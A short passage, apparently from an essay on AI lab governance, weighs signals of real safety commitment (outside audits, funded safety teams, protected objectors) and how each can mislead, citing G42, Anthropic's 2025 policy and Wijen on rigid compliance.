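- An outsider who is free to publish bad news checks whether the lab followed its rules. G42 promises such an audit every year, and Anthropic's 2025 policy promised one about as often, but limited it to procedure. The lab usually decides what the outsider may see, so a clean report may reflect a narrow assignment. A lab can also follow its rules too rigidly. Wijen argues that where nobody is sure what works, strict compliance can leave an organization without the flexibility to achieve its purpose.

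- A safety team gets the money and computing power it was promised, and people who object to a launch keep their jobs and their influence. A lab that only wants to look careful has little reason to spend so much on people who might obstruct it. But a lab can label ordinary product work as safety research, which makes the spending look larger than it is. An objector may also keep her job because nobody listens to her.
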